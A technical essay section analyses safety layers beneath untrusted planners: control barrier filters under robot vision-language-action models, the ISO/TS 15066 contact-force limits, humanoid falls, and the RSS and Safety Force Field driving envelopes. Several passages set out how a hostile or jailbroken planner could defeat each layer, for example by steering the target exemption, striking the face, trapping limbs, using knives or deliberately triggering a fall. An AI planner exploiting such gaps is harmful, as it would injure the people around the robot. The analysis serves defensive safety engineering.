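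Designers can include the worst case in the model. If the filter assumes that the person may walk towards the robot at up to 1.4 m/s, the braking point at 1 m/s moves from 0.75 m to 1.45 m. Hsu and his co-authors call this a robust guarantee, because it holds for everything within the stated bounds. A probabilistic guarantee instead permits failure with a small probability. Hsu and his co-authors consider it suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare failures may be acceptable. But a probabilistic guarantee rests on the assumption that failures happen by chance, and a hostile planner that learned which conditions defeat the filter could steer the robot into them on purpose.

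It also matters what the filter does when no command meets the condition. Suppose the person takes a step forward and the robot is now 0.65 m away at 1 m/s, so that *h* is −0.1 m. Meeting the condition would now require braking at 2.2 m/s², which the robot can't do. Full braking is still the best response, and it stops the robot 0.4 m from the person. A filter that reported an error and passed on the planner's command would do far worse.

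### What the planner still chooses

A filter that changes commands only as much as its safety limit requires leaves every other decision to the planner. The robot in the example can't come closer than 0.5 m to a person under its own power, but the planner can still direct it to approach a particular person, follow them from room to room at 0.6 m, or park in a doorway.

Designers can add more barriers, for example one for each person and one for each fragile object. The solution to the optimisation problem then has to meet one condition per barrier. This narrows the planner's choices, provided that some command still meets every condition. However, each new barrier needs an *h* that the robot can compute from its sensors, such as a distance.

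### Filters beneath vision-language-action models

Researchers have started to put these filters under VLAs. Three recent tests use SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with everyday objects in the way. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built it from 16 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. Each task has one version where the obstacle stands near the target and one where it blocks the arm's path. Each version was run 50 times, for 1,600 runs in all.

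The AEGIS filter needs the position and shape of the obstacle, which a vision-language-action model (VLA) doesn't output. A separate vision-language model therefore uses the scene and the instruction to identify the single most critical obstacle. Other software locates that object in the camera images and fits an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around it. A control barrier function then keeps this ellipsoid apart from the one around the robot's gripper. The filter step itself takes about 0.36 milliseconds, under 2% of the control cycle.

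The safety filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the objects in the scene at every step and treats all of them as obstacles except the one the VLA is reaching for. The researchers found that a small part of the VLA's internal attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the image, reliably points to that object, so the filter uses it to identify the target. If the signal is unclear, the filter treats every object as an obstacle. The researchers also added a version of the tasks in which the obstacle moves during the run.

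*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended AEGIS from the gripper to the wrist and forearm, and tracked a moving obstacle from one camera image to the next. Agarwal also tested the method on a small physical arm with a bottle or box in its way. All three papers used versions of the same VLA, π0.5, in the runs below. The figures for Park's team are averages over the benchmark's four task groups.

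| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, still obstacles | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues, still obstacles | 82.3% | 27.4% | 56.4% | 69.3% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Agarwal, still obstacles | 83.4% | 27.0% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
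| Agarwal, mostly moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, physical arm | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs | 13 of 16 runs | 11 of 16 runs |

Success here means that the robot finished the task, whether or not it hit something on the way. In simulation, the filters cut collisions by more than half in every test without noticeably lowering the success rate. In some tests the success rate rose, because an arm that knocks over a carton often buries the object it was supposed to pick up. Agarwal ran AEGIS from its public code, with a different model to name the obstacle, and got a collision rate of 30.8% on the still obstacles. This is close to the figure Hu's team reported, so the main result seems reproducible.

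The benchmark defines collisions strictly. In Agarwal's runs, an obstacle moving by a total of just over a millimetre counts as a collision, even if the robot never touched it. On the tasks with mostly moving obstacles, runs with recorded contact between robot and obstacle fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On the tasks with still obstacles, the remaining collisions were also milder. The obstacle moved by a median of 33 mm when a filter covered the gripper, wrist and forearm, compared with 148 mm without a filter.

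Despite its mathematical guarantee, the filter still lets through a collision in more than a quarter of runs. Hu et al. attribute this mostly to perception errors, in which the vision-language model names the wrong object or the software underestimates an object's size.

Their proof assumes that the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle, and it doesn't cover the rest of the arm. Agarwal tested how much perception errors contribute to collisions by giving the filter the obstacle's exact shape and position, which no real robot would have. When the filter covered the gripper, wrist and forearm, this reduced the collision rate with still obstacles from 25.2% to 14.4%. Better perception would therefore prevent many of the remaining collisions, but not all. Other assumptions also fail, because the filter holds each command for a twentieth of a second, only approximates how the forearm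 will move, and leaves the elbow and upper arm uncovered.

In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of safety layer under a VLA on a physical arm. The hazards were known because the researchers drew boxes around the obstacles by hand, which nobody would do for a household robot. The VLA alone often hit the table or knocked things over. With the layer, every recorded run stayed within the limits, but the average task took 25 seconds instead of 23, and the success rate was slightly lower on two of the three tasks.

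An old estimate of an obstacle's position is dangerous when the obstacle moves. Park's team also tested a filter that was given the obstacle's exact position at the start of the run but never updated it. The filter worked well when obstacles stayed still, but when they moved, the robot collided in 70.8% of runs, barely better than the 76.3% with no filter.

None of the three tests used a hostile planner. The instructions were ordinary, and the VLA hit things because it was clumsy. The collision rates therefore don't show how well the filters would work against a planner that tried to cause collisions, and there are reasons to expect them to do worse.

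The main weakness is that the planner, or the instruction it follows, influences what the filter protects. In the proof above, the planner's command has no effect on the safe set. Park's filter breaks this separation because it exempts whatever the VLA is reaching for. If a jailbroken VLA reached for a person's face, the filter would probably treat the face as the target and remove it from the list of obstacles. The exemption exists because a robot that avoids every object can't pick anything up. Hu's and Agarwal's filters have a similar weakness, because the model that names the obstacle reads the instruction first. If told to stab the doll in Sun's experiment, that model would probably name something else on the table as the obstacle. Both filters also protect only one object at a time.

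A hostile planner could also swing the robot's elbow into someone, since none of the three filters covers the elbow. Park's filter passes gripper commands through unchanged, so the planner could open the gripper above a person. If the optimisation in Agarwal's filter has no solution, the filter carries out the VLA's original command and logs the event. Park's filter makes an emergency stop instead, which is safer with an untrusted planner.

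These weaknesses come from how the researchers connected the filters to the VLAs. Designers could avoid some of them by protecting every person in view regardless of the instruction, and by making a controlled stop the default whenever the optimisation fails. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) take the first of these measures in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, where they train a wheeled robot's filter to avoid a moving person whatever the navigation model proposes. But their filter is a neural network that imitates the optimisation from camera images, so any safety proof for the optimisation does not carry over to it. Most training examples needed no correction, so the team had to keep the network from learning to pass the planner's commands through unchanged. They also trained it on random commands from across the robot's range, which should help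 against a planner that gives strange commands, though random commands are a weaker test than commands chosen to get past the filter.

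## How much injury power and force limits allow

Power and force limiting allows contact, unlike the filters beneath VLAs, which are meant to prevent it but don't always succeed. Engineers choose the robot's speed, force and shape so that a collision stays below the maximum force and pressure set for the part of the body the robot hits. The protection therefore depends on how badly a collision within those limits can hurt someone.

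The contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people. In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the revision included these limits unchanged as Annex M. It also moved away from calling robots themselves collaborative and uses the term only for applications, which in practice means a particular robot with a particular tool doing a particular job. This definition is awkward for a robot with a language-driven planner, because its job changes with every request.

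### The pain tests behind the numbers

ISO/TS 15066 sets a pressure limit and a force limit for each region of the body, and the two are based on different kinds of evidence.

The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, which DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, commissioned. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body, from the forehead to the calf. A device slowly pressed a small plunger, which DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes as angular, into the skin until the pressure began to hurt. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists the resulting limits, which range from 110 N/cm² at the temple to 300 N/cm² at the pad of the forefinger. Each limit is the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three in four of them felt pain at or below it.

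To set the force limits, researchers at DGUV's own institute reviewed 180 published sources and chose values below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to rate injuries. The limits run from 65 N for the face, roughly the weight of 7 kg, to 220 N for the thigh and knee, roughly the weight of 22 kg.

All these values apply to sustained pressing, such as when an arm traps someone's hand against a table. For contact shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 doubles them, because tissue tolerates a short load better. DGUV took the factor of two from two older studies and considers it conservative, since the literature mostly reports larger factors.

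Some of the force limits turned out to be generous when researchers later tested them on people. DGUV reports that nobody had verified the existing limits this way, and that new studies exposed over 100 people to both pinching and impacts. For the impacts, the researchers swung a weighted pendulum at one spot on the body, slightly faster each time, until the volunteer said it hurt. With a blunt, padded pendulum, pain began on average at 91 N on the breastbone and 209 N on the back of the hand. The researchers proposed brief-contact limits of 110 N and 250 N for these spots, compared with the current limit of 280 N for both.

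None of the volunteers suffered even a slight injury, but the researchers stopped each test when the volunteer first felt pain. Earlier studies with volunteers suggest that bruising or swelling starts at around three times the force that first causes pain. If that ratio holds, a permitted blow of 280 N to the breastbone is close to the force at which an average adult starts to bruise. This is a rough estimate, because only 20 people took blows to the breastbone and, unlike in a real collision, each body part was strapped in place.

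Early research on robot safety drew on car-crash and other impact studies. Zanella and his co-authors explain that these studies measure how much energy the body can absorb before the damage is irreversible. A robot that stayed just under such a threshold could still hurt people badly, so ISO's choice of mild pain as the reference point is much more protective. How much it protects people in practice depends on how often ISO's limits keep contact near mild pain.

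### From a force to a speed

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that robots which stop after detecting contact react too slowly to reduce the first spike of force by much. A robot therefore usually has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone, and ISO/TS 15066 derives the maximum speed from the force limit.

The derivation treats the robot as a single mass *m*_R moving at speed *v*, the body part as a mass *m*_H at rest, and the skin and flesh between them as a spring of stiffness *k*.

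1. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum doesn't change, so that speed is *m*_R*v*/(*m*_R + *m*_H).
2. At that moment the two masses have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is ½*μv*², where *μ* = (1/*m*_H + 1/*m*_R)⁻¹.
3. The spring holds the missing energy. A spring under force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*).
4. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

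*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

The force peaks when the spring is shortest, so the limit is the same whether the robot then bounces off or keeps pushing the person along. Zanella et al. make this point because ISO's derivation assumes a collision with no bounce, an assumption that is rarely true and is unnecessary.

The formula requires the robot's effective mass, which ISO/TS 15066 estimates as half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole mass of the tool and load. An arm with 24 kg of moving parts and a combined tool and load of 3 kg therefore has an estimated effective mass of 15 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the values for the human body, and its forces and stiffnesses match DGUV's table for every region.

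The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and a brief-contact limit of 2 × 140 = 280 N. With a 15 kg robot, *μ* is 10.9 kg, and the formula gives a speed limit of about 0.54 m/s.

For the **hand**, the effective mass is 0.6 kg, the stiffness is 75 N/mm and the limit is again 280 N. The reduced mass *μ* is only 0.58 kg, and the permitted speed is about 1.35 m/s.

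The hand tolerates the faster robot because the impact knocks the hand out of the way. At 1.35 m/s, the hand absorbs only 0.5 J of the robot's roughly 13.6 J of kinetic energy.

In the same model, braking after contact comes too late because the force peaks about 33 milliseconds after the first touch for the chest and about 4 milliseconds for the hand.

A speed limit of this kind is useful when nobody trusts the planner. DGUV requires the people who measure contact forces to switch off any limit that isn't a safety function, or to assume the highest speed and force the robot can reach without it. The test therefore already covers a planner that always commands full speed, as long as a certified controller enforces the remaining limits and the planner can't change them. However, *A General Safety Framework* points out that most methods assume contact is always possible and so keep the robot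 slow even when nobody is near, which gives owners a reason to loosen the limits.

### A planner that chooses where to hit

The formula protects a body region only if the installer considered that region. In a factory the installer can usually tell which regions matter. DGUV says trapped hands and forearms determine the settings in most cases, because workers reach into the robot's area. But a hostile planner can direct the robot at other parts of the body.

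The table shows the peak force the formula predicts when the same 15 kg robot hits different parts of the body. The slowest speed, 0.26 m/s, keeps the peak on a trapped hand within 280 N. The other two speeds are for the chest and a free hand.

| Body part | Limit for the peak | At 0.26 m/s | At 0.54 m/s | At 1.35 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 140 N | 280 N | 700 N |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 50 N | 110 N | 280 N |
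| Hand, trapped against a surface | 280 N, then 140 N | 280 N | 570 N | 1,430 N |
| Face | 65 N, with no allowance for brief contact | 130 N | 270 N | 680 N |
| Forehead | 130 N, with no allowance for brief contact | 190 N | 380 N | 960 N |

A robot moving slowly enough to meet the chest limit can still hit a face with about four times the force listed for the face. Even at the speed that meets the limit for a trapped hand, it can hit a face with twice the listed force. A single speed that met the limits for every listed body part would be about 0.13 m/s, at which an arm takes almost eight seconds to move one metre.

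ISO/TS 15066 has no brief-contact values for the head because it currently does not allow impacts to the head or neck, according to slides by Fraunhofer IFF, the German research institute that analysed the newer tests. DGUV tells installers to rule out contact with the head by design, even under foreseeable misuse, and never to let the eyes or larynx become a point of contact. Installers usually do this by restricting where the arm can move, for example by keeping large movements low over a table. This works for adults standing at a workbench, but the same boundary in a kitchen leaves a seated child's head within reach, and a robot on wheels can drive to someone asleep on a sofa.

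The planner can also look for something to trap a person against. Zanella and his co-authors point out that ISO/TS 15066 does not explicitly include a trapped body part in its speed formula. They recommend treating *m*_H as infinite in that case, since the body part can't recoil and has to absorb all of the robot's energy. For a hand on a worktop, this gives the 0.26 m/s in the table, or 0.13 m/s if the first peak also has to stay below the 140 N limit for lasting pressure. A factory can remove many of the places where an arm could trap someone, but homes are full of worktops, walls, beds and floors that a hostile planner could use.

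Once the arm has trapped someone, it can keep pushing. The hand limit of 140 N is about the weight of 14 kg, and DGUV's table sets no maximum duration. The Mainz volunteers ended each test as soon as the pressure began to hurt, so their results offer little evidence about the effects of being held down for ten minutes. DGUV requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes, and accepts trapping only for the arms and hands. The listed points on the neck are at the side and back, and the throat has no limit of its own because the robot isn't supposed to reach it.

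A hostile planner could also exploit errors in the estimate of the robot's mass. An arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the blow, and Zanella and his co-authors note that ISO's simple estimate is too low in some postures. If the arm in the example had an effective mass of 30 kg instead of 15 kg, it would hit the chest at the permitted 0.54 m/s with about 350 N. That force is 25% over the limit, but the blow need not trigger an alarm because the speed is permitted. In ordinary use the robot would rarely be in its worst posture during a collision, but a hostile planner could choose that posture.

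The formula also treats each collision separately, so an arm that stays under the limit can strike the same place again a few seconds later, as many times as the planner commands. The pendulum tests included repeated blows about five seconds apart, but each series ended when the volunteer first felt pain, so they can't show what further blows do to a spot that is already sore. ISO's draft for machinery in general, *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts*, does classify contacts by frequency as well as type, but it covers the body only up to the shoulders.

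### People the tests left out

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and the later studies took only people of working age with no medical condition that could have caused complications. Even within this group, the results varied a good deal. At many points on the body, including the breastbone, men tolerated significantly more force than women before they felt pain. For ethical reasons, no young children or frail older people took part, but these are the people a household robot is most likely to meet during the day.

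If an engineer adapts the formula to a toddler by changing only the body mass, it wrongly permits a higher speed. If a toddler's chest behaves like a mass of 10 kg instead of 40 kg, *μ* falls to 6 kg and the permitted speed rises from 0.54 to 0.72 m/s, because a lighter body moves out of the way more easily. The formula is safe for a toddler only if the engineer also lowers the force limit and adjusts the stiffness, and these experiments provide no values for either.

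DGUV's guide excludes household robots, but ISO's standard for service robots in homes and businesses covers physical contact. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which will replace the standard's 2014 edition, was a final draft in its approval phase in June 2026.

### Knives, kettles and heavy pots

A robot arm can measure or estimate the force it exerts, but the damage also depends on the area over which the force spreads. For sustained contact, the limits for the abdomen are 110 N of force and 140 N/cm² of pressure. If a blunt gripper pushes with 110 N over 5 cm², the pressure is 22 N/cm², well below the pressure limit. If the gripper holds a kitchen knife whose tip measures one square millimetre, the same 110 N could give identical force readings but produces 11,000 N/cm², almost 80 times the limit.

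DGUV (2019) explains that the pressure limits apply to semi-sharp robot surfaces and the force limits to blunt ones, so neither set was meant for blades. Installers are supposed to keep sharp edges out of the application, or round and pad them, and then check the result with a pressure sensor. DGUV also considers large, angular or heavy workpieces unsuitable for power and force limiting.

Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked at a 2016 safety conference whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. Under the 2025 standard, somebody has to answer that question for each application. Under DGUV's guide, owners should repeat the measurements after a change of program or parts. A planner can change both within a minute by picking up a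 different object and moving it along a new path. If owners took the rule literally, they would have to repeat the measurements after almost every command.

Zanella et al. suggest using control strategies and path planning to make sharp objects safer, for instance by changing how the robot moves while it holds one. This makes sense when the planner is competent and its goals are benign. Otherwise, a lower layer has to provide the protection, and it would need to know that the object is a knife. A cruder option is to let the robot pick up only objects the installer has approved, which would work but would also rule out much of what people want a kitchen robot to do.

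The two limits do not cover heat or chemicals. A robot can spill a kettle over someone's lap without touching them, and a gentle touch with a hot pan can cause a burn without exceeding any value in the table. Pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup, as in Sun's experiments, takes almost no force.

The formula does account for the load's mass, which counts in full towards the robot's effective mass. If the planner swaps a 3 kg load for a 10 kg one without slowing down, the force on the chest in the example rises from 280 N to about 320 N. An installer can allow for this by assuming the heaviest load the arm can carry. But the limit on the arm's contact force doesn't apply if the robot drops the load, because the arm isn't touching anyone. A 5 kg pot that falls one metre lands with about 49 J, roughly 30 times the energy that the chest absorbs at the permitted limit.

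### Robots that fall over when the power goes

The last resort for an arm bolted to a table is to cut the power, which engages the brakes and stops the arm. A two-legged robot has to balance constantly to stay upright, so it can fall on someone nearby if it loses power.

Humanoid robots are getting heavier, and some now weigh close to 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, says in the report that a robot that heavy can fall over and crush a person. The makers say they know of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, though one kicked a small child during a performance in China.

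A falling robot can release far more energy than the contact limits allow a person to absorb. An 80 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground releases about 700 J when it falls flat, while a person's chest absorbs 1.6 J at the 280 N limit. Much of the 700 J would go into the floor and the robot itself, but even 1% of it would be more than four times what the limit allows.

This undermines the usual logic of a low-level safety layer. If the safety controller cuts the power after every violation, a hostile planner could walk the robot up to someone and deliberately break a speed limit, and the robot would fall on the person even though the safety layer had worked as designed. The experiments on jailbroken robots described earlier did not try this, but the planner would only need to be able to position the robot and trigger a stop.

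Manufacturers deal with the risk of falling in different ways. The German company Neura Robotics says that its 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid first tries to regain its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself. This controlled collapse works only if the robot keeps some control over its joints after the fault. The American company Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robot on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which gives it a low centre of mass.

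Slow walking reduces the harm from collisions but not from falls. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, as Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports. If ISO's estimate of effective mass also held for a walking robot, an 80 kg humanoid would count as 40 kg, and at 0.5 m/s it would hit a person's chest with about 350 N. This exceeds the 280 N limit for brief contact, so the suggested speed alone does not keep a large humanoid within the limits.

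ISO is working on a standard for legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright, a project approved in May 2025. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told a conference in Seoul that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and aimed to publish around May 2028. In June 2026 the document, ISO/CD 25785-1, was a committee draft under consultation, an early stage at which its requirements can still change.

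ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and leaves out robots for household use. It also leaves out hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. A separate second part, still to come, will cover how to install these robots safely for a particular application. Some companies already plan to sell humanoids for homes, where people are less likely to have been trained to keep clear of a robot that may fall.

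## Distance rules beneath driving planners

Hitting a person at 20 m/s (72 km/h) would far exceed every force limit for robot arms, so the layer beneath a driving planner has to prevent collisions rather than soften them. A *driving safety envelope* does this with formulas for the distances a vehicle must keep and for what it must do when a distance becomes too short.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed the best-known envelope, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS requires a car never to cause a collision and to make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. It does not require the car to avoid every collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from driving into it, and a rule forbidding such positions would keep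 it out of traffic. The formulas are one interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law, the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others.

The Mobileye team also wanted formulas because proving safety statistically would take too much driving. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the researchers thought society would expect machines to have one per billion. Demonstrating that by driving would take around 30 billion miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) shows how far even a company with one of the longest records is from that distance. Any change to the planning software would also mean starting again, whereas a formula that doesn't depend on the planner would stay valid.

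### The gap to the car ahead

In RSS, a following car is at a safe distance if it can avoid a crash in the following worst case. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect. The following car takes a moment to respond, and may even speed up during that moment. It then brakes at a rate that its makers guarantee, until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*_r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*_r + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*)

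Here *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, *b* is its guaranteed braking, and *B* is the hardest braking expected from the front car. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, *a* is 3 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s².

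1. During the response time, the rear car covers 10.4 m and speeds up to 21.5 m/s.
2. It then needs 57.8 m to stop.
3. The front car stops after 25 m.
4. The gap must cover the difference, 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m, or about 2.2 seconds of driving.

The front car brakes harder, so once the two cars have the same speed, the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so comparing the stopping points is enough.

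The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 63 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 35 m |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Own braking of 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 68 m |

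If the rule assumes a wrong value, a car can crash even when it follows the rule exactly. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that started 43.2 m behind can hit it at 6.3 m/s. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² but a wet road cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the impact speed can reach 10.7 m/s, or 39 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails when the front car brakes harder than *B*, the maximum they assume, and that the rear car cannot determine how good the front car's brakes are. Raising *B* covers more cases but makes the car drive more cautiously. If *B* were infinite, the car would have to drive as if every moving car ahead were parked, and normal traffic would be impossible. They therefore want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads and for human drivers.

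IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in 2022 by the engineers' association IEEE, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to include, such as how hard a car ahead may brake. It does not set the values for these assumptions. Where no regulator sets them, the carmaker chooses, and it has a commercial reason to prefer values that permit shorter gaps, because other drivers will keep cutting in front of a car that leaves 60 m ahead of it in city traffic.

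### Sideways distance and the proper response

The lateral formula works the same way. RSS assumes that each car may drift a little faster towards the other during the response time and then corrects its steering. A car that drifts sideways at speed *u* can still travel this far towards its neighbour:

*s* = *uρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*u* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*)

This time *a* and *b* are sideways acceleration and braking, which are much smaller. For two cars that aren't moving apart, the safe lateral distance is the sum of their two values of *s*, plus a small allowance because no car holds its lane perfectly. With a response time of 0.5 s, *a* of 0.2 m/s², *b* of 0.8 m/s² and an allowance of 0.2 m, two cars with no sideways speed need about 0.26 m between them. If one drifts toward the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 0.73 m, and at 1 m/s they need 1.5 m.

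Cars in neighbouring lanes are often side by side, and cars in the same lane have no lateral distance, so RSS counts a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too short. The *proper response* depends on which distance became too short last. If the cars were side by side and one drifted over, both must stop moving towards each other. If one was behind the other and came too close, the rear car may take its response time and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car may also brake, but no harder than *B*. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must also swerve or brake to avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another.

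The proof that a car which always responds properly never hits a car ahead from behind uses induction.

1. Two cars can't touch until the situation has become dangerous.
2. When it becomes dangerous, the gap is exactly the safe distance, which by definition leaves enough room for the proper response.
3. The rear car keeps responding until the gap is safe again or until it has stopped. Once it has stopped, it may not set off while the gap is too short.
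4. The next danger therefore begins from a safe gap, and the argument repeats.

The proof assumes that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than *B*. A longer version covers lane changes and shows that if every car on a multi-lane road responds properly, none collide. When many cars are nearby, RSS sets a maximum acceleration for the car with respect to each of them, and the car obeys the smallest. The Mobileye team chose rules that could never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, it could have to accelerate and brake at once.

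Other researchers have checked part of this argument by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, and proves that the rule for following distance prevents collisions. It then translates the model into Python, preserving the proof, to compare it with simulated cars.

Like the guarantee for robot safety filters, these proofs hold whatever the planner commands. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the planner accelerates for the whole response time before the layer takes over.

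### Safety Force Field and emergency braking

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes NVIDIA's alternative. Every road user has a *safety procedure*, which for a car usually means braking firmly and straightening up. Its *claimed set* is every place and time it could occupy while braking anywhere between that procedure and the physical maximum. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must carry out their safety procedures or do something at least as good. A road user's claimed set never grows while it carries out its procedure, so if everyone complies, the sets never overlap and nobody collides.

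Julia Ng, in *DRIVE Labs*, describes Nvidia's Safety Force Field as a safety filter under another planner, human or automated. Any command it substitutes must be at least as safe as the safety procedure. It can combine braking with steering, for example to move onto a drivable hard shoulder when braking alone isn't enough.

For one car behind another, the two models are similar. With the braking values from the example, the claimed sets overlap once the gap falls to 25 m. RSS gives 43 m because it adds the response time and the possible acceleration. NVIDIA's team left reaction time out of the core rule so that one standard based on visible behaviour can apply to all cars, and expects each maker to add its own margin.

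The two models differ more in dense traffic. Nistér and his co-authors argue that a model that treats lateral and longitudinal distance separately, and requires at least one to be safe, can't let a car nudge diagonally into a crowded lane, because neither distance is safe at that point. Their model considers both directions together and allows the manoeuvre. They also argue that basic collision avoidance shouldn't depend on right of way, since a misread sign or traffic light could then weaken it.

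Mobileye replied within days in *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), calling Safety Force Field a close replica of RSS with new names for the same concepts. Its technical objection was that NVIDIA hadn't specified the safety procedure, apart from one example that Mobileye considered too simple to produce useful driving. It argued that nobody can build or evaluate the model without that procedure. The complaint is fair because the white paper's guarantee depends on the procedure, though the post reads as much like a patent dispute as a scientific reply.

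RSS and Safety Force Field differ less on right of way than they appear to. RSS gives some routes priority, but a car with priority must still brake for somebody who has entered its path at a safe distance. Suppose a pedestrian waits at a red light beside a crossing. RSS allows an approaching car with a green light to pass at normal speed, on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, the car isn't to blame under RSS. Safety Force Field requires braking regardless of fault, but it can't stop the car any sooner once the pedestrian is in the road. NVIDIA's team therefore adds a separate check that doesn't assume pedestrians have seen the car.

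Both models can only use what the sensors report. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use redundancy so that at least two independent systems detect every object. Nistér and colleagues calculate the limits from the most pessimistic value in each measurement's error range, and let three or more perception systems vote on which commands are acceptable. Either method would fail if its systems shared a blind spot. Later researchers have tried to account for uncertainty in perception in RSS and to calibrate its values on recordings of ordinary driving. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, refers to several such attempts.

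Another criticism comes from *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which says that RSS imposes an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and gives permission to drive assertively. It argues that because the inventors of RSS wrote it only as equations of motion, nobody could derive the logical consequences of those obligations. The paper therefore writes the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* instead proves facts about motion and does not address the social meaning of the rules.

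Ordinary automatic emergency braking guarantees much less than either model. A simple version estimates the time to a collision by dividing the gap by the closing speed, and brakes when that time is too short. Two cars at the same speed have no closing speed, so a planner could follow 5 m behind another car at 20 m/s without triggering it. If the front car then braked at 8 m/s² and the rear car braked equally hard half a second later, they would collide with a speed difference of 4 m/s. Emergency braking can still make a crash much milder, and it doesn't require agreement about who is to blame. But false alarms give companies a reason to switch it off, as Uber had done before its test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

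### Checkers beneath today's driving planners

Some driving planners now reason in words. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model for driving, writes out its reasoning about the scene before generating a trajectory (*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, 2026). The first version has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

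NVIDIA combines such a model with a classical safety stack. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Ali Kani writes that the Mercedes-Benz CLA has a learned system that goes from sensor data to driving, while the classical stack runs in parallel and provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Constellation Research reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the full system. Kani doesn't explain how the car decides when the two systems disagree, so it's unclear from his account whether the classical stack can overrule the learned one.

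Accounts of Alpamayo's role differ. NVIDIA says on its product page that the model runs on the learned side of the car's software. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes it as a large "teacher" that developers use to train smaller models for vehicles.

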